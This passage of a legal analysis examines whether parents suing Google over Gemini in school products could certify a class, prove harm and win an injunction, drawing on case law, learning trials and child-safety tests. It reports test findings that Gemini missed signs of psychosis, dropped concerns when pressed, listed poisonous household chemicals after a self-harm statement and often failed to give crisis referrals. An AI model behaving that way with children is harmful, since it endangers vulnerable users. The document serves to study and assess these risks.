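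The parents can ask to change their class definition later, but Google has fought such changes before. Writers and artists suing Google over AI training added two class definitions and three subclass definitions in their request for certification, and Google accused them of "class-litigation-by-ambush," according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Asks to Strike Class Allegations from AI Copyright Suit* (2025).

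### What the parents must show

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal court. Under Rule 23(a), every class must meet four requirements:

- numerosity: the class is too large for everyone to join the suit individually
- commonality: the members share at least one question of law or fact
- typicality: the named plaintiffs' claims resemble those of the other members
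- adequacy: the named plaintiffs and their lawyers will protect all the members' interests

The parents can easily show numerosity. Typicality depends more on the individual family. In the Bloomberg story that Claims Journal carried, for example, one mother said she had bought her son a Chromebook. Her claim may be atypical if he signs in with a personal account, because his school's settings wouldn't apply.

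A class must also fit one of the categories in Rule 23(b). The parents want only court orders, so they will probably rely on Rule 23(b)(2), which applies when the defendant has acted or refused to act "on grounds that apply generally to the class". Plaintiffs who want damages normally have to use Rule 23(b)(3).

| | Class seeking an order, Rule 23(b)(2) | Class seeking damages, Rule 23(b)(3) |
|---|---|---|
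| Main extra requirement | One order would suit the whole class | Common questions predominate over individual ones, and a class action is the best way to resolve the dispute |
| Notice | The judge may require it | Every member whom the plaintiffs can reasonably identify must get it |
| Leaving the class | Members have no right to leave, though a judge may let them | Every member can opt out |

The parents seek only court orders, not damages, so they avoid the predominance test, which often defeats product liability classes because each person used the product differently. They also don't have to calculate damages for each of millions of children, and they may not have to pay to notify them all. In *Eisen v. Carlisle & Jacquelin* (1974), the Supreme Court held that an investor seeking damages for a class had to pay for individual notice to 2.25 million people.

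The judge will look at evidence as well as the complaint before deciding whether to certify the class. The losing side can then ask the Fifth Circuit to review the decision immediately, but that court can decline.

### Is there one answer for every pupil?

The leading case on commonality is *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). A few women sued on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former employees, saying that Wal-Mart discriminated against women in pay and promotion. The company left most of those decisions to local managers at about 3,400 stores. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the women had not shown a common question, because different managers could have had different reasons for their decisions. A common question must have an answer that settles something central to every member's claim "in one stroke".

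Google will probably argue that school administrators, like Wal-Mart's managers, make their own decisions. The United States has about 13,000 school districts, each with its own settings, so two pupils using the same model of Chromebook may have very different access to AI.

The parents can answer that they are challenging Google's design, not the administrators' decisions. Google also switched Gemini on by default for many school accounts in August, whereas the women in *Dukes* could not point to a similar decision by Wal-Mart's head office. This answer will be less convincing once the November policy leaves that choice to each school.

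Some questions about the design do seem to have one answer. Torney wrote in August that once Gemini is on, administrators can't stop pupils from discussing personal, emotional or mental health topics with it. If that is still true, it is true at every school that has turned Gemini on. Other questions depend on the child:

| Question | Is the answer the same for every pupil? |
|---|---|
| Could Google let schools turn off AI answers in Search but keep the links? | Yes |
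| Can schools that turn on Gemini block conversations about mental health? | Probably |
| Did Google warn families before switching Gemini on in August? | Mostly, though some schools may have told families themselves |
| Is the design unreasonably dangerous? | Only partly, because the danger varies with the child's age and the feature, and the legal test varies by state |
| Did Gemini injure the child? | No |

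*Dukes* requires only one common question, but two later Fifth Circuit cases show how hard it can be to find a suitable one.

In *M.D. v. Perry* (2012), nine children sued Texas officials on behalf of about 12,000 children in long-term foster care, alleging too few caseworkers and other failings. The trial judge certified the class, but the Fifth Circuit reversed because the judge had not explained how answering the supposedly common questions would resolve each child's claim. Under this ruling, the parents have to go through the elements of each count and show which ones the judge could decide for every pupil at once. Listing things the pupils have in common, such as using Google's software, isn't enough. The foster children later narrowed their case and obtained certification, and in 2018 the Fifth Circuit upheld part of their victory.

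*Yates v. Collier* (2017) is the parents' best precedent. Prisoners sued over the summer heat in a Texas prison whose housing areas had no air conditioning. The state argued that about 1,450 men whose ages and health varied could not share a claim, especially since they had access to fans, cold showers and cooler rooms. The Fifth Circuit upheld the class because the trial judge had found that the heat put every man at substantial risk of serious harm despite those measures. The parents can similarly argue that Gemini puts every pupil at risk, even if some are more vulnerable than others, and that schools' settings don't protect them well enough.

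The comparison is seriously flawed because the prisoners did not have to prove that the heat had made each of them ill. The Eighth Amendment forbids officials to expose prisoners to a substantial risk of serious harm. Product liability and negligence claims usually require an injury that has already happened, so a judge could find that Gemini is dangerous and still not know whether any particular pupil has a valid claim.

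The Third Circuit faced this problem in *Barnes v. American Tobacco* (1998), in which Pennsylvania smokers sought a Rule 23(b)(2) class to make tobacco companies fund a programme to monitor their health. The court refused to certify the class because questions such as whether each smoker was addicted made it too varied, even though Rule 23(b)(2) has no predominance test. *Barnes* does not bind a Texas judge, but pupils' use of Gemini probably varies more than smokers' use of cigarettes. A six-year-old may see an occasional AI Overview, while a 17-year-old may write every essay with the Gemini app. Google's default setting treats both as under 18, which helps the parents argue that its design choices were the same for both, though the pupils' injuries could still differ.

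### Would one order help them all?

In *Dukes*, all nine justices agreed that a Rule 23(b)(2) class can be certified only if a single court order would help every member. The Fifth Circuit also requires that the defendant have harmed the members in essentially the same way, and that the plaintiffs specifically describe the order they want.

The foster children in *M.D.* had trouble here too, because some of what they wanted would have required separate decisions about individual children. The prisoners in *Yates* wanted the state to keep the heat index in their housing below a set limit, which would cool the whole unit. Removing Gemini from the education products or keeping it off by default resembles the order the *Yates* prisoners wanted. A parental consent rule would lead to different results in different families, but Google would still be following one rule. The parents would have much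 more trouble if they asked Google to assess each child's dependence on AI and adjust Gemini accordingly.

Of the three invented pupils in the discussion of standing, Owen uses Gemini for schoolwork and Priya sees AI Overviews when she searches, so removing both features would affect them at school. Maya's district already blocks Google's AI tools, so the order would protect her only against new features or a change in district policy. If the class contains many pupils like Maya, Google could argue that it includes people with no injury. The Supreme Court agreed to consider whether damages classes can include uninjured people in *Labcorp v. Davis* (2025), but dismissed the case without deciding. The parents could avoid most of the dispute by excluding pupils like Maya, but the class would then be smaller and its membership would change whenever a school changed its settings.

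### The laws of many states

The Fifth Circuit has been sceptical of nationwide product liability classes since *Castano v. American Tobacco* (1996). A trial judge had certified a class of everyone in the country addicted to nicotine. The Fifth Circuit reversed, partly because the judge had not examined how differences between the states' laws would affect a trial. It also noted that courts had no experience of trying such addiction claims, so nobody could tell which issues would dominate. That concern could also apply to claims over children's dependence on chatbots, which are just as new.

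In *Cole v. General Motors* (2007), owners of Cadillac DeVilles complained that their side airbags could inflate without a crash. The cars shared the alleged defect, but the Fifth Circuit rejected a nationwide class because the owners had not shown that differences among the states' warranty laws were manageable. The plaintiffs have to analyze those differences themselves and can't just assure the judge that the laws are similar.

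Both cases involved damages classes and the predominance test, so neither directly controls a class that seeks only a court order. But a judge normally has to apply the law of each child's home state to the injury claims, and whether Gemini is defective is not a single question if California and Indiana define a defect differently. In *In re St. Jude Medical* (2005), the Eighth Circuit rejected a Rule 23(b)(2) class of heart-valve patients who wanted medical monitoring, partly because state laws on monitoring differed.

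A judge can divide a class into subclasses, each with its own law and its own representative. The eight families could represent their own states, which have about two-fifths of the US population. For the other states, the parents would have to group states with similar laws and persuade the judge that the differences within each group don't matter. That would be difficult for the design defect claim and harder for the privacy claim, because New York does not recognise the kind of privacy claim the parents probably want to bring.

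Subclasses would be much less useful if the judge dismissed the seven families from outside Texas for lack of personal jurisdiction. The Texas family would then struggle to represent anyone but other Texans. That would still be a very large class, since the state's public schools have about 5.5 million pupils, but Google could comply with an order by changing its settings only in Texas.

The Section 1983 count avoids the problem because federal law is the same everywhere, but it is also the count a judge is most likely to dismiss early.

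### Families who want Gemini

Some parents presumably like what Gemini does for their children. A nationwide class would probably include them, and they would have no right to opt out. Google will say that the eight families can't represent parents whose children would lose something useful.

The defense can cite *Pickett v. Iowa Beef Processors* (2000), in which cattle producers sued a meat packer over purchasing agreements that allegedly pushed down the price of cattle. The Eleventh Circuit held that they could not represent producers who had used those agreements and benefited from them. The case continued with a narrower class of producers who had sold on the open market.

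The parents have a more favourable precedent in a Texas school case. In *Horton v. Goose Creek Independent School District* (1982), pupils in a district east of Houston challenged its use of drug-sniffing dogs. The trial judge refused to certify a class because some pupils and parents supported the searches. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a class action is not barred because some members are willing to tolerate a violation of their rights. A judge in Marshall must follow *Horton*, which weakens Google's objection.

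However, *Horton* was about constitutional rights, and the parents will probably have to rely on product liability. Texas courts weigh a design's usefulness against its risks, so families who find Gemini useful would supply evidence for Google. The conflict is also worse if the parents insist on removing Gemini from schools. An order giving each family a choice would let satisfied families keep it, and Google would still have a single rule to follow. The parents could also limit the class to families who object, but they would need a clear way to identify those families, such as a refusal form sent to the school.

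A judge could let families opt out of a Rule 23(b)(2) class. Opting out would help them only if Google could keep Gemini on for their children while removing it for everyone else. That seems possible for the Gemini app, because administrators can already choose different settings for different groups.

### The risk to later damages suits

If the judge certifies a class and Google then wins, the judgment binds every member, including families who have never heard of the case. If the judge refuses to certify the class, a win for Google binds only the named families. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Smith v. Bayer* (2011) that a failed attempt to certify a class does not bind the people who would have been in it.

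If the class loses, claim preclusion could stop its members from suing later for damages, because people who have lost a case generally can't bring the same claim again to ask for something different. But courts often make an exception for members of a class that sought only a court order, not damages. In *Bogard v. Cook* (1978), the Fifth Circuit let an injured Mississippi prisoner sue for damages even though he had belonged to a class that sued over conditions in the same prison.

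Issue preclusion is the more serious risk. It stops people from disputing a finding again, even in a different kind of claim. If the Texas judge found that Gemini's design was not defective, Google could try to use that finding against any class member who later sued over an injury. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court held that findings by a judge alone can settle an issue that a jury would otherwise have decided in a later case.

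This risk could prevent certification. In *McClain v. Lufkin Industries* (2008), Black employees of an East Texas manufacturer had given up compensatory damages, which made a Rule 23(b)(2) class easier to obtain. The Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal to certify that class, warning that easier certification might not justify giving up other workers' remedies. Google can argue that the parents are likewise giving up the remedies of children whose injuries are much more serious than their own children's.

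A nationwide class could include Emma, the 13-year-old suing Google in California over her conversations with AI Mode. The EdTech Law Center represents both her and the Texas parents. A loss in Texas could damage her case, so Google may argue that the firm's duties to Emma and to the parents conflict.

The case may also overlap with *Schwarz v. Google*, the proposed class action over pupils' data. The families in that case want punitive damages and a jury trial, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google tools required for classwork are allegedly being used to build data*. A ruling on the Texas privacy count could affect them if both cases concern the same data.

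The parents can reduce the danger by excluding children who already have damages suits and by asking the judge to state that the judgment leaves other members' damages claims open. That statement would deal with claim preclusion but might not stop Google from relying on particular findings in later suits. Notifying families and letting those with serious injuries leave the class would be safer, but the parents would then lose some of the advantages of Rule 23(b)(2).

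### Why a nationwide order probably needs a class

*Trump v. CASA* (2025) makes certification much more important. Several federal judges had issued nationwide injunctions against President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, protecting even people who were not parties to the cases. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that judges probably lack the power to issue such universal injunctions. A judge can give the plaintiffs complete relief, but can't go further just to help other people.

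The defendants in *CASA* were government officials, but the Court relied on limits to federal judges' general power to issue injunctions, so the rule should protect Google too. Without a class, Google could offer to turn Gemini off for the 11 children and leave everyone else's settings unchanged.

The Court recognised that an order for one plaintiff sometimes has to help others. An order to turn down loud music, for example, benefits all the neighbours. The parents could argue that switching off one child's account doesn't help much when classmates use Gemini and the teacher sets work that assumes pupils have it. That might justify an order covering a classroom or a school, but it would hardly justify a nationwide one, because Google's software already lets administrators apply different settings to different pupils.

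A certified class would largely solve this problem, because the judge could protect all its members. *CASA* left class actions available, and within two weeks a New Hampshire judge provisionally certified a class of children whom the citizenship order would affect. Those children were all challenging one presidential order on the same legal ground, whereas Gemini's effects depend on what each school allows and what each child does. Justice Samuel Alito also warned in *CASA* that judges should not use loosely defined classes to bring back universal injunctions.

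In an emergency, the parents may be able to get relief before a court fully certifies the class. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), the Supreme Court temporarily protected a proposed class of Venezuelan detainees from deportation before it was certified. But the detainees could have been deported within hours, and a judge is unlikely to treat access to classroom software as equally urgent.

I think the parents have little chance of certifying a nationwide class on the injury claims. They would have a better chance if they limited the class to Texas pupils whose accounts have Gemini turned on and asked for control instead of removal, though proof of individual injury would still be a problem.

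### Anonymity

KQED agreed not to name the Berkeley plaintiff in order to protect their child's identity. In a federal case, a plaintiff needs a judge's permission to keep their own name out of the record, but court rules normally require filings to identify minors only by their initials.

The Fifth Circuit let a Mississippi family challenge school prayer anonymously in *Doe v. Stegall* (1981), partly because the family had faced threats and the case involved children. The court has been less willing to allow anonymity in suits against private businesses, whose reputations can suffer while their accusers stay unnamed. The parents' best argument for anonymity is that naming a parent would reveal which child's chatbot conversations the court was examining. Google would still need the names privately to find the children's account records, and the judge could order it to keep them confidential.

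## What studies of AI and pupils could prove in court

If the parents' claims survive a motion to dismiss, they will have to prove that Gemini harms pupils. The research they reportedly cite does little to prove this. DeepMind has warned that AI assistants could cause "intellectual deskilling", but that work does not measure Gemini's effect on schoolchildren. The surveys on homework show that more students use AI, but they don't show that it hurts them. Test scores in Boston, Denver and New York City could have fallen for many reasons, and nobody has shown that the pupils who did worse were the ones using Gemini.

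The parents can also testify about their own children. The Berkeley parent told KQED that pupils now have "a nearly omniscient tool that does their work for them". That is useful evidence about one family, but the parents need studies, and expert witnesses to explain them, to show that Gemini harms pupils in general.

### Trials of AI and learning

The best evidence on learning comes from randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets a tool, so that the groups are otherwise similar. Four recent trials have produced mixed results.

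The most useful study for the parents is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025). Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school practised maths with their usual books and notes, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the pupils without AI, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. When everyone then took an exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the pupils who had practised without it, and the tutor group scored about the same as those pupils.

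Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so the difference came from the design. That helps the parents argue that a safer design exists. Google can answer that the trial covered a few sessions of one subject at one school and used another company's model from 2023. It can also say that its Guided Learning feature works like the tutor version.

Google has favourable evidence from its own trial. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led work with a Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The stronger pupils gained most.

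The other two trials were less encouraging. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor. Scores rose slightly, about as much as they do with Khan Academy alone, and pupils seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses at a US university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

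| Trial | Who took part | Tool | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | High school pupils | GPT-4 as a chatbot or a tutor | Exam scores 17% lower with the chatbot, about the same with the tutor |
| Sierra Leone | School pupils | Google's Gemini tutor | Up 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee | Middle school pupils | Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Small gains |
| US university | University students | An AI tutor built into the course | Down 0.37 standard deviations |

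Only the Sierra Leone trial tested Google's own tutor, and none of the four trials tested AI Overviews or AI Mode. Using a tutor in a lesson run by a teacher is very different from having a company put an answer above a pupil's search results. The Turkish chatbot is the closest match to AI Mode, because both will do the work if a pupil asks.

*AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know* (Meltzer, 2026) reports that a new review of research on AI in education found limited benefits for students, though some tools save teachers time. Weak evidence of benefit doesn't prove harm. But Texas judges weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, so the parents would need less evidence of harm if Google could show only a small benefit.

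### Tests of what Gemini tells children

On mental health, the parents have tests of Gemini's replies but, as far as news reports show, no trial that followed real pupils.

One of these tests is KORA, the child-safety benchmark on which Gemini 3 Flash scored 24%. EdTech Law Center says the model failed dozens of measures of how it handles young people's mental health and passed only three. One AI model plays a child and talks to the system, and another scores each conversation 0, 1 or 2. The tests cover 26 kinds of risk. KORA also has a benchmark for apps, which are tested through the ordinary interface with all the built-in safeguards on. The apps benchmark would be better evidence of what a child sees, though pupils' school accounts may have different settings.

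Google can point to a much better result. Koetsier reports in *Gemini 3 Just Scored 100% On A Critical Test* that Gemini 3 was the first major model to get a perfect score on CARE, a test of how AI responds to self-harm and mental health crises. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because KORA covers many more risks and tested Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller, faster model in the same family. An expert for either side would have to explain why one test is more relevant to pupils than the other.

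#### Common Sense Media's ratings

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested the school version of the Gemini app and in January rated it "High" risk. *Gemini K–12* (2026) reports that the app missed signs of psychosis and mania, and dropped its concerns when a tester insisted that nothing was wrong. It responded appropriately to one statement about self-harm, but listed poisonous household chemicals in its next reply.

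The same assessment contains good evidence for Google. The app consistently told pupils that it was a computer and refused romantic role-play, which weakens the allegation that Google fails to make clear its chatbots aren't human. The testers also praised its privacy protections and said that Google doesn't use student data for advertising or to train its models. They found that administrators could review pupils' conversations, but teachers could not.

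In July, Common Sense Media gave Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode its worst rating, "Unacceptable". Its report, *Google Search* (2026), covers more than 2,600 interactions on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. For each feature, the testers identified 214 prompts that called for a crisis hotline or a medical referral. AI Overviews gave one 58% of the time and AI Mode 77%, while the testers' minimum standard was 95%. AI Overviews also missed 29% of explicit statements about suicide. AI Mode completed all 180 homework assignments it was given.

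AI Mode did much better on suicide alone, giving a hotline or referral in 96% of cases. The parents can use the gap between the two features as evidence that a safer design was available. *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (Grabenstein, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney, who leads the testing, as saying the gap shows "it's a design choice". But the 96% figure helps Google defend against the claim under California's companion chatbot law, which requires a suicide-prevention procedure.

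Google told Grabenstein that the testers had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" and that it could not reproduce many of the responses. This may be partly because AI answers vary from one search to the next. Google also told the testers that it had changed how its AI handled some of the prompts. After the organisation rated other versions of Gemini in 2025, Google disputed the methods but acknowledged that some responses "weren't working as intended" (Business Standard, 2025).

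Google has other grounds for attacking the July results. The testers used family accounts, not school accounts, and did not study long-term effects or measure how many children type such things into a search box. The Youth AI Safety Institute, the part of Common Sense Media that runs the tests, also lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its funders, though it says it alone controls its results.

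To show that the AI made things worse, the parents also need to compare it with ordinary search. In one test, AI Mode responded to a hint of suicidal thoughts with links instead of an answer, and some of the links led to forums where people discuss suicide. A pupil using Google Search without AI could find the same pages.

Google probably has the data for that comparison. KORA says in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that only AI companies can see what children ask and when they show distress. In discovery, the parents could ask for anonymised records from pupils' accounts and have an expert analyse them. Google's August change may be a poor natural experiment because, as Torney notes, it affected only schools that already let pupils use the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. Comparing Los Angeles schools before and after the district disabled AI Overviews might work better.

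### What a judge will accept

The parents can't use a safety rating alone as proof, because a written report by someone who isn't testifying is usually hearsay. They need a witness who did the testing, or an expert who can reasonably rely on the results. Google's own statements are easier to use against it. If Google fixes a problem, the parents generally can't cite the fix to prove that the earlier version was defective, but they can cite it to show that a safer design was feasible if Google disputes that.

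Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the court, rests on enough facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether a method has been tested, how often it errs, and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it. *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* says that KORA publishes its conversations, scores and methods, which is an advantage here because Google's experts can check them.

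A judge can exclude an expert who relies on a good study if the study is too far removed from the facts of the case. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with huge doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts, because a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. Google will make the same argument against an expert who uses a trial of university students to explain how AI Overviews affect a nine-year-old.

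The parents' expert evidence would face somewhat less strict screening if a judge, rather than a jury, decided the case. The Fifth Circuit said in *Gibbs v. Gibbs* (2000) that most of *Daubert*'s safeguards are less essential when a judge decides the facts. But the parents may need strong expert evidence well before trial. In *Prantil v. Arkema* (2021), a case about pollution from a Texas chemical plant, the same court held that experts must meet the full *Daubert* standard when plaintiffs ask a judge to certify a class.

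### Did Gemini harm this pupil?

Courts distinguish general causation, which means that a product can cause a kind of harm, from specific (or individual) causation, which means that it caused a particular person's harm. The Turkish experiment is some evidence that a chatbot can weaken learning, but it can't show why Owen, the invented pupil, got worse at writing.

Texas has a strict rule for using statistics to get from the first part to the second. In *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), parents blamed an anti-nausea drug, Bendectin, for their daughter's missing fingers. A jury agreed, but the Texas Supreme Court overturned the verdict. It held that when plaintiffs rely on population studies to prove causation, the studies should show that the product more than doubled the risk. The plaintiffs must also show that they resemble the people in the studies and rule out other plausible causes with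 reasonable certainty. In *Merck v. Garza* (2011), a case about the painkiller Vioxx, the court required at least two studies that showed a statistically significant doubling.

An invented example shows why the court chose that threshold. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 pupils without Gemini have a mental health crisis in a school year, and that 15 in every 10,000 similar pupils with Gemini do. The relative risk is 1.5. If Gemini accounts for the whole difference, it caused five of the 15 crises, or a third. A judge who knew only that a pupil had used Gemini and had a crisis would put the chance that Gemini caused it at one in three. The parents have to show that Gemini more likely than not caused the crisis, so the rate among pupils with Gemini would have to be more than 20 in every 10,000, double the rate without it.

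Risks this small are also hard to measure. With 10,000 pupils in each group, a difference of five pupils could easily arise at random. Researchers would need roughly 80,000 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference at that rate.

The rule suits learning even less well, because learning loss is a matter of degree, and whether a given loss satisfies the rule can depend on the pass mark. Suppose Gemini lowered every pupil's score by 0.37 standard deviations on a test whose scores followed a bell curve. If 10% of pupils failed before, about 18% would fail afterwards, which is less than double. If the pass mark were lower and only 5% failed before, just over 10% would fail afterwards, which is more than double.

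The parents can avoid the rule if they have direct evidence. Nobody could observe the drug's effect on an unborn child in the Texas case, but a chatbot leaves a written record. If Gemini urged a child to run away and the child left home that night, the transcript would matter far more than a relative risk. Texas courts sometimes accept this kind of proof. In *Morgan v. Compugraphic* (1984), a healthy office worker became ill soon after she started work beside a typesetting machine that leaked fumes, and the Texas Supreme Court accepted her own testimony as evidence of the cause. Emma's records make her case strong in the same way. The cause of a slow decline in a pupil's writing is harder to prove with such evidence, because the pupil's teachers, sleep and phone could all have contributed.

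### Does the doubled-risk rule matter without damages?

The *Havner* rule helps a court decide who should be paid. In the invented example, Gemini caused five of 15 crises but nobody can tell which five, so paying all 15 families would make Google pay for ten crises it didn't cause. A court order removing Gemini doesn't raise that problem, because it would prevent the five crises whichever pupils they would have affected. Among a million pupils, that would mean 500 fewer crises a year.

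Relative risk is also a poor guide to whether an order is worthwhile. A product that tripled a one-in-a-million risk would pass the Texas test, but removing it from a million pupils would prevent only two injuries. The judge should care more about how many pupils Gemini harms, how badly, and how many it helps.

Google has a reasonable answer, because the parents still have to prove an injury even though they have given up damages. It would also be odd if evidence too weak to win compensation for one child were enough to change software for millions.

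The most sensible approach is to require the parents to prove, with transcripts, school records or medical evidence, that Gemini probably injured at least one of the 11 children. When the judge then decides how far an order should reach, studies that reliably show a smaller increase in risk than *Havner* requires should count. The parents would separately have to show irreparable harm. The Texas Supreme Court wrote the *Havner* rule for damages claims and hasn't settled whether it applies when plaintiffs seek only an order, so a judge in Marshall could take this approach. On the evidence reported so far, the parents would still have trouble proving such an injury.

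## What order the parents want and whether a judge could grant it

Even if the parents prove that Gemini injured one of the 11 children, the judge will have to decide what Google must do about it. Federal judges have wide discretion over injunctions and often give a winning plaintiff less than the plaintiff requested.

The parents mainly want an order requiring Google to "eliminate" any access to Gemini in its education products, Faisal reports. Tech Justice Law's announcement describes a broader order to disable Google's "numerous AI features" in those products. An order about access to Gemini would probably still let Google use AI behind the scenes to rank search results, which the broader order might prohibit.

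If the judge won't go that far, the parents propose 11 alternatives. Faisal describes four measures among them:

- keep Gemini off by default on school accounts
- require verifiable parental consent before anyone can switch it on
- give schools an off switch for the AI features in Search
- stop Google from making Search depend on accepting AI

Google has already promised the first of these, but a court order would stop it from breaking that promise. A parental consent requirement would let a family refuse Gemini even if the school wanted it. The two measures on Search would leave the decision to schools, and the off switch would be more useful. If a judge only banned the condition on Search, Google could comply by withdrawing Search from schools, and a judge is unlikely to force a company to keep supplying a free product.

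A judge could also order independent safety evaluations before Google gives pupils a new AI feature. Press reports don't mention this request, but they give no description of at least seven of the alternatives.

The parents also want declaratory relief, meaning a formal statement of their rights. A declaration that Gemini's design is defective wouldn't force Google to change anything, but schools and regulators would notice it. If Google ignored the declaration, the parents could go back to the judge and ask for an order.

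### What the parents gain and lose by not seeking damages

The parents must still prove an injury, but they don't have to put a dollar value on a year of weaker writing practice. The trial can focus on Google's software instead of each family's losses. Google also can't easily portray the families as being after its money.

The parents gave up a lot of bargaining power in return. California's companion chatbot law, for example, lets an injured person claim at least $1,000 per violation, so a class of one million injured California pupils could have claimed at least $1 billion. Companies often settle to avoid a risk of that size. Here the worst outcome for Google is an order to change its school products, which would cost it much less.

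Google can't end this case in the usual way, by paying the class and leaving the product alone. Any class settlement that gave families something of value would have to change the software or the rules for using it. The parents may prefer that, even if it makes a settlement less likely.

Their lawyers are also taking a financial risk. In a damages class action, the lawyers usually receive a share of the money. Here they would depend on laws that make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. Section 1983, the California chatbot law and the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act all do this, but product liability and negligence law generally do not, so the lawyers could win the order on the design claim and still recover no fees from Google.

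#### Why a judge would probably decide the case

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in federal court for the kinds of cases that English common law courts once heard, which are mostly claims for money. Separate courts without juries issued injunctions, so when a plaintiff seeks only an injunction, neither side has a right to a jury.

The request for a declaration makes this slightly less certain. The right to a jury on such a request depends on the kind of lawsuit that would otherwise have raised the same question. People normally bring negligence and product liability claims for damages, so the parents could argue that a jury should decide whether Google was negligent. Google would reply that the declaration only supports the injunction.

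The judge could also use an advisory jury, whose verdict the judge is free to reject, or hold an ordinary jury trial if both sides agree. In *Epic Games v. Google*, Epic, which makes Fortnite, sought no damages, but a San Francisco jury still decided in 2023 that Google had run its Android app store as an illegal monopoly. The appeals court rejected Google's argument that a judge should have decided the case. But Google had countersued Epic for money, and it has no obvious claim against these parents.

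Google has paid to avoid a jury before. In 2024 it gave the US government about $2.3 million, the full damages claimed in a case over advertising technology, so that a Virginia judge would decide the case without a jury. The judge then ruled mostly against Google.

Not having a jury probably hurts the parents, since jurors may be more easily moved than a judge by a child's conversations about suicide. But a judge has to explain the findings in writing, and the Fifth Circuit can overturn findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong. Careful findings would make a complicated order easier to defend on appeal.

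### The test for a permanent injunction

In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a jury had found that eBay infringed another company's patent. An appeals court said that an injunction should almost always follow. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a plaintiff who wants a permanent injunction must satisfy a four-part test:

- the plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury
- money and other legal remedies can't adequately compensate for it
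- an injunction is justified after weighing the hardships to each side
- an injunction would not harm the public interest

The test applies well beyond patent cases. Texas courts have their own requirements for injunctions, but they overlap so much with the federal test that the choice between the two is unlikely to decide this case.

#### Irreparable harm

The parents say in the complaint that Google is "irreparably damaging the education and well-being of youth", according to ABC News. They argue that a child goes through third grade only once and can't later get back the practice they missed. The Berkeley parent made a similar point to KQED, saying that pupils using AI no longer learn from their own mistakes. The harm could also be permanent for a child who talks to a chatbot about suicide, because the child could die.

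Google can answer that pupils often catch up after an illness or a year with a weak teacher, and that trials of AI tutors have had mixed results. It can also say that a family can avoid the harm without a court order. Administrators can turn off Gemini in Classroom for some pupils and not others, so a parent can ask the school to turn it off for one child. If the school refuses, Google will say that the school is to blame.

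The parents have the better argument on serious mental health harm, if they can show that one of the 11 children is still at risk. Their argument about learning is weaker because it depends on showing a lasting loss, and none of the trials measured the long-term effects of Google's school products.

#### Whether money would be enough

Google could point out that other families are suing it for damages over Gemini, which suggests that the law already offers injured children a remedy. The parents' decision not to seek damages doesn't by itself show that damages would be inadequate.

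The Ninth Circuit dealt with a similar tactic in *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020). Kathleen Sonner had sued the maker of a drink advertised as good for joints. Shortly before trial, she dropped her claim for damages and asked for about $32 million in restitution instead, so that a judge would decide the case without a jury. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her case because she had not shown that damages would have been inadequate.

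*Sonner* would bind a judge in California but not one in Texas. It is also easy to distinguish, because Sonner wanted what amounted to damages for past purchases, and the parents want to change what happens next. Damages paid in 2029 wouldn't stop a child from using Gemini in 2027. A child who kept using it might also have to sue repeatedly as new injuries appeared, and courts have long accepted the need for repeated suits as a reason to grant an injunction. The parents should be able to meet this part of the test if they prove the harm is continuing.

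#### The balance of hardships

If Google had to remove Gemini, it would spend engineering time and lose its position in the competitive market for AI tutors. The removal would also disrupt lessons that teachers have built around the software. The parents would weigh these hardships against the risk to a child's health, and few judges would put a company's market share first. The parents could add that Google created part of the hardship by building Gemini into so many products before anyone had settled whether it was safe for pupils.

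But a judge can look for a less burdensome way to protect the children. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the US Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico during training without the required water pollution permit. The trial judge ordered the Navy to apply for a permit but let the training continue, and the Supreme Court upheld that approach. By the same reasoning, a judge who found Gemini's design defective could give Google six months to fix it and leave Gemini in schools in the meantime.

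#### The public interest

Both sides will say they are defending education. Google spokesperson José Castañeda said the company is focused on building "understanding and critical thinking skills", Quasim reports. Google can also argue that thousands of elected school boards are better placed than one judge to decide what belongs in a classroom. Some pupils with disabilities may also depend on AI tools to read or write.

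The parents can cite the public reaction. Claims Journal reports that lawmakers, parents and Google employees fiercely criticised the November policy. In their letter to federal agencies, members of Congress accused Google of using taxpayers' money to treat pupils "as guinea pigs". This criticism shows public concern, but it isn't evidence of harm, and most of it is about schools losing their choice.

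Each side can therefore use local control against the other. Google can argue that removing Gemini entirely would overrule every school board that wants it. The parents can argue that the Search switch is needed because schools that want Google Search without AI Overviews can't currently count on getting it.

### An order before trial

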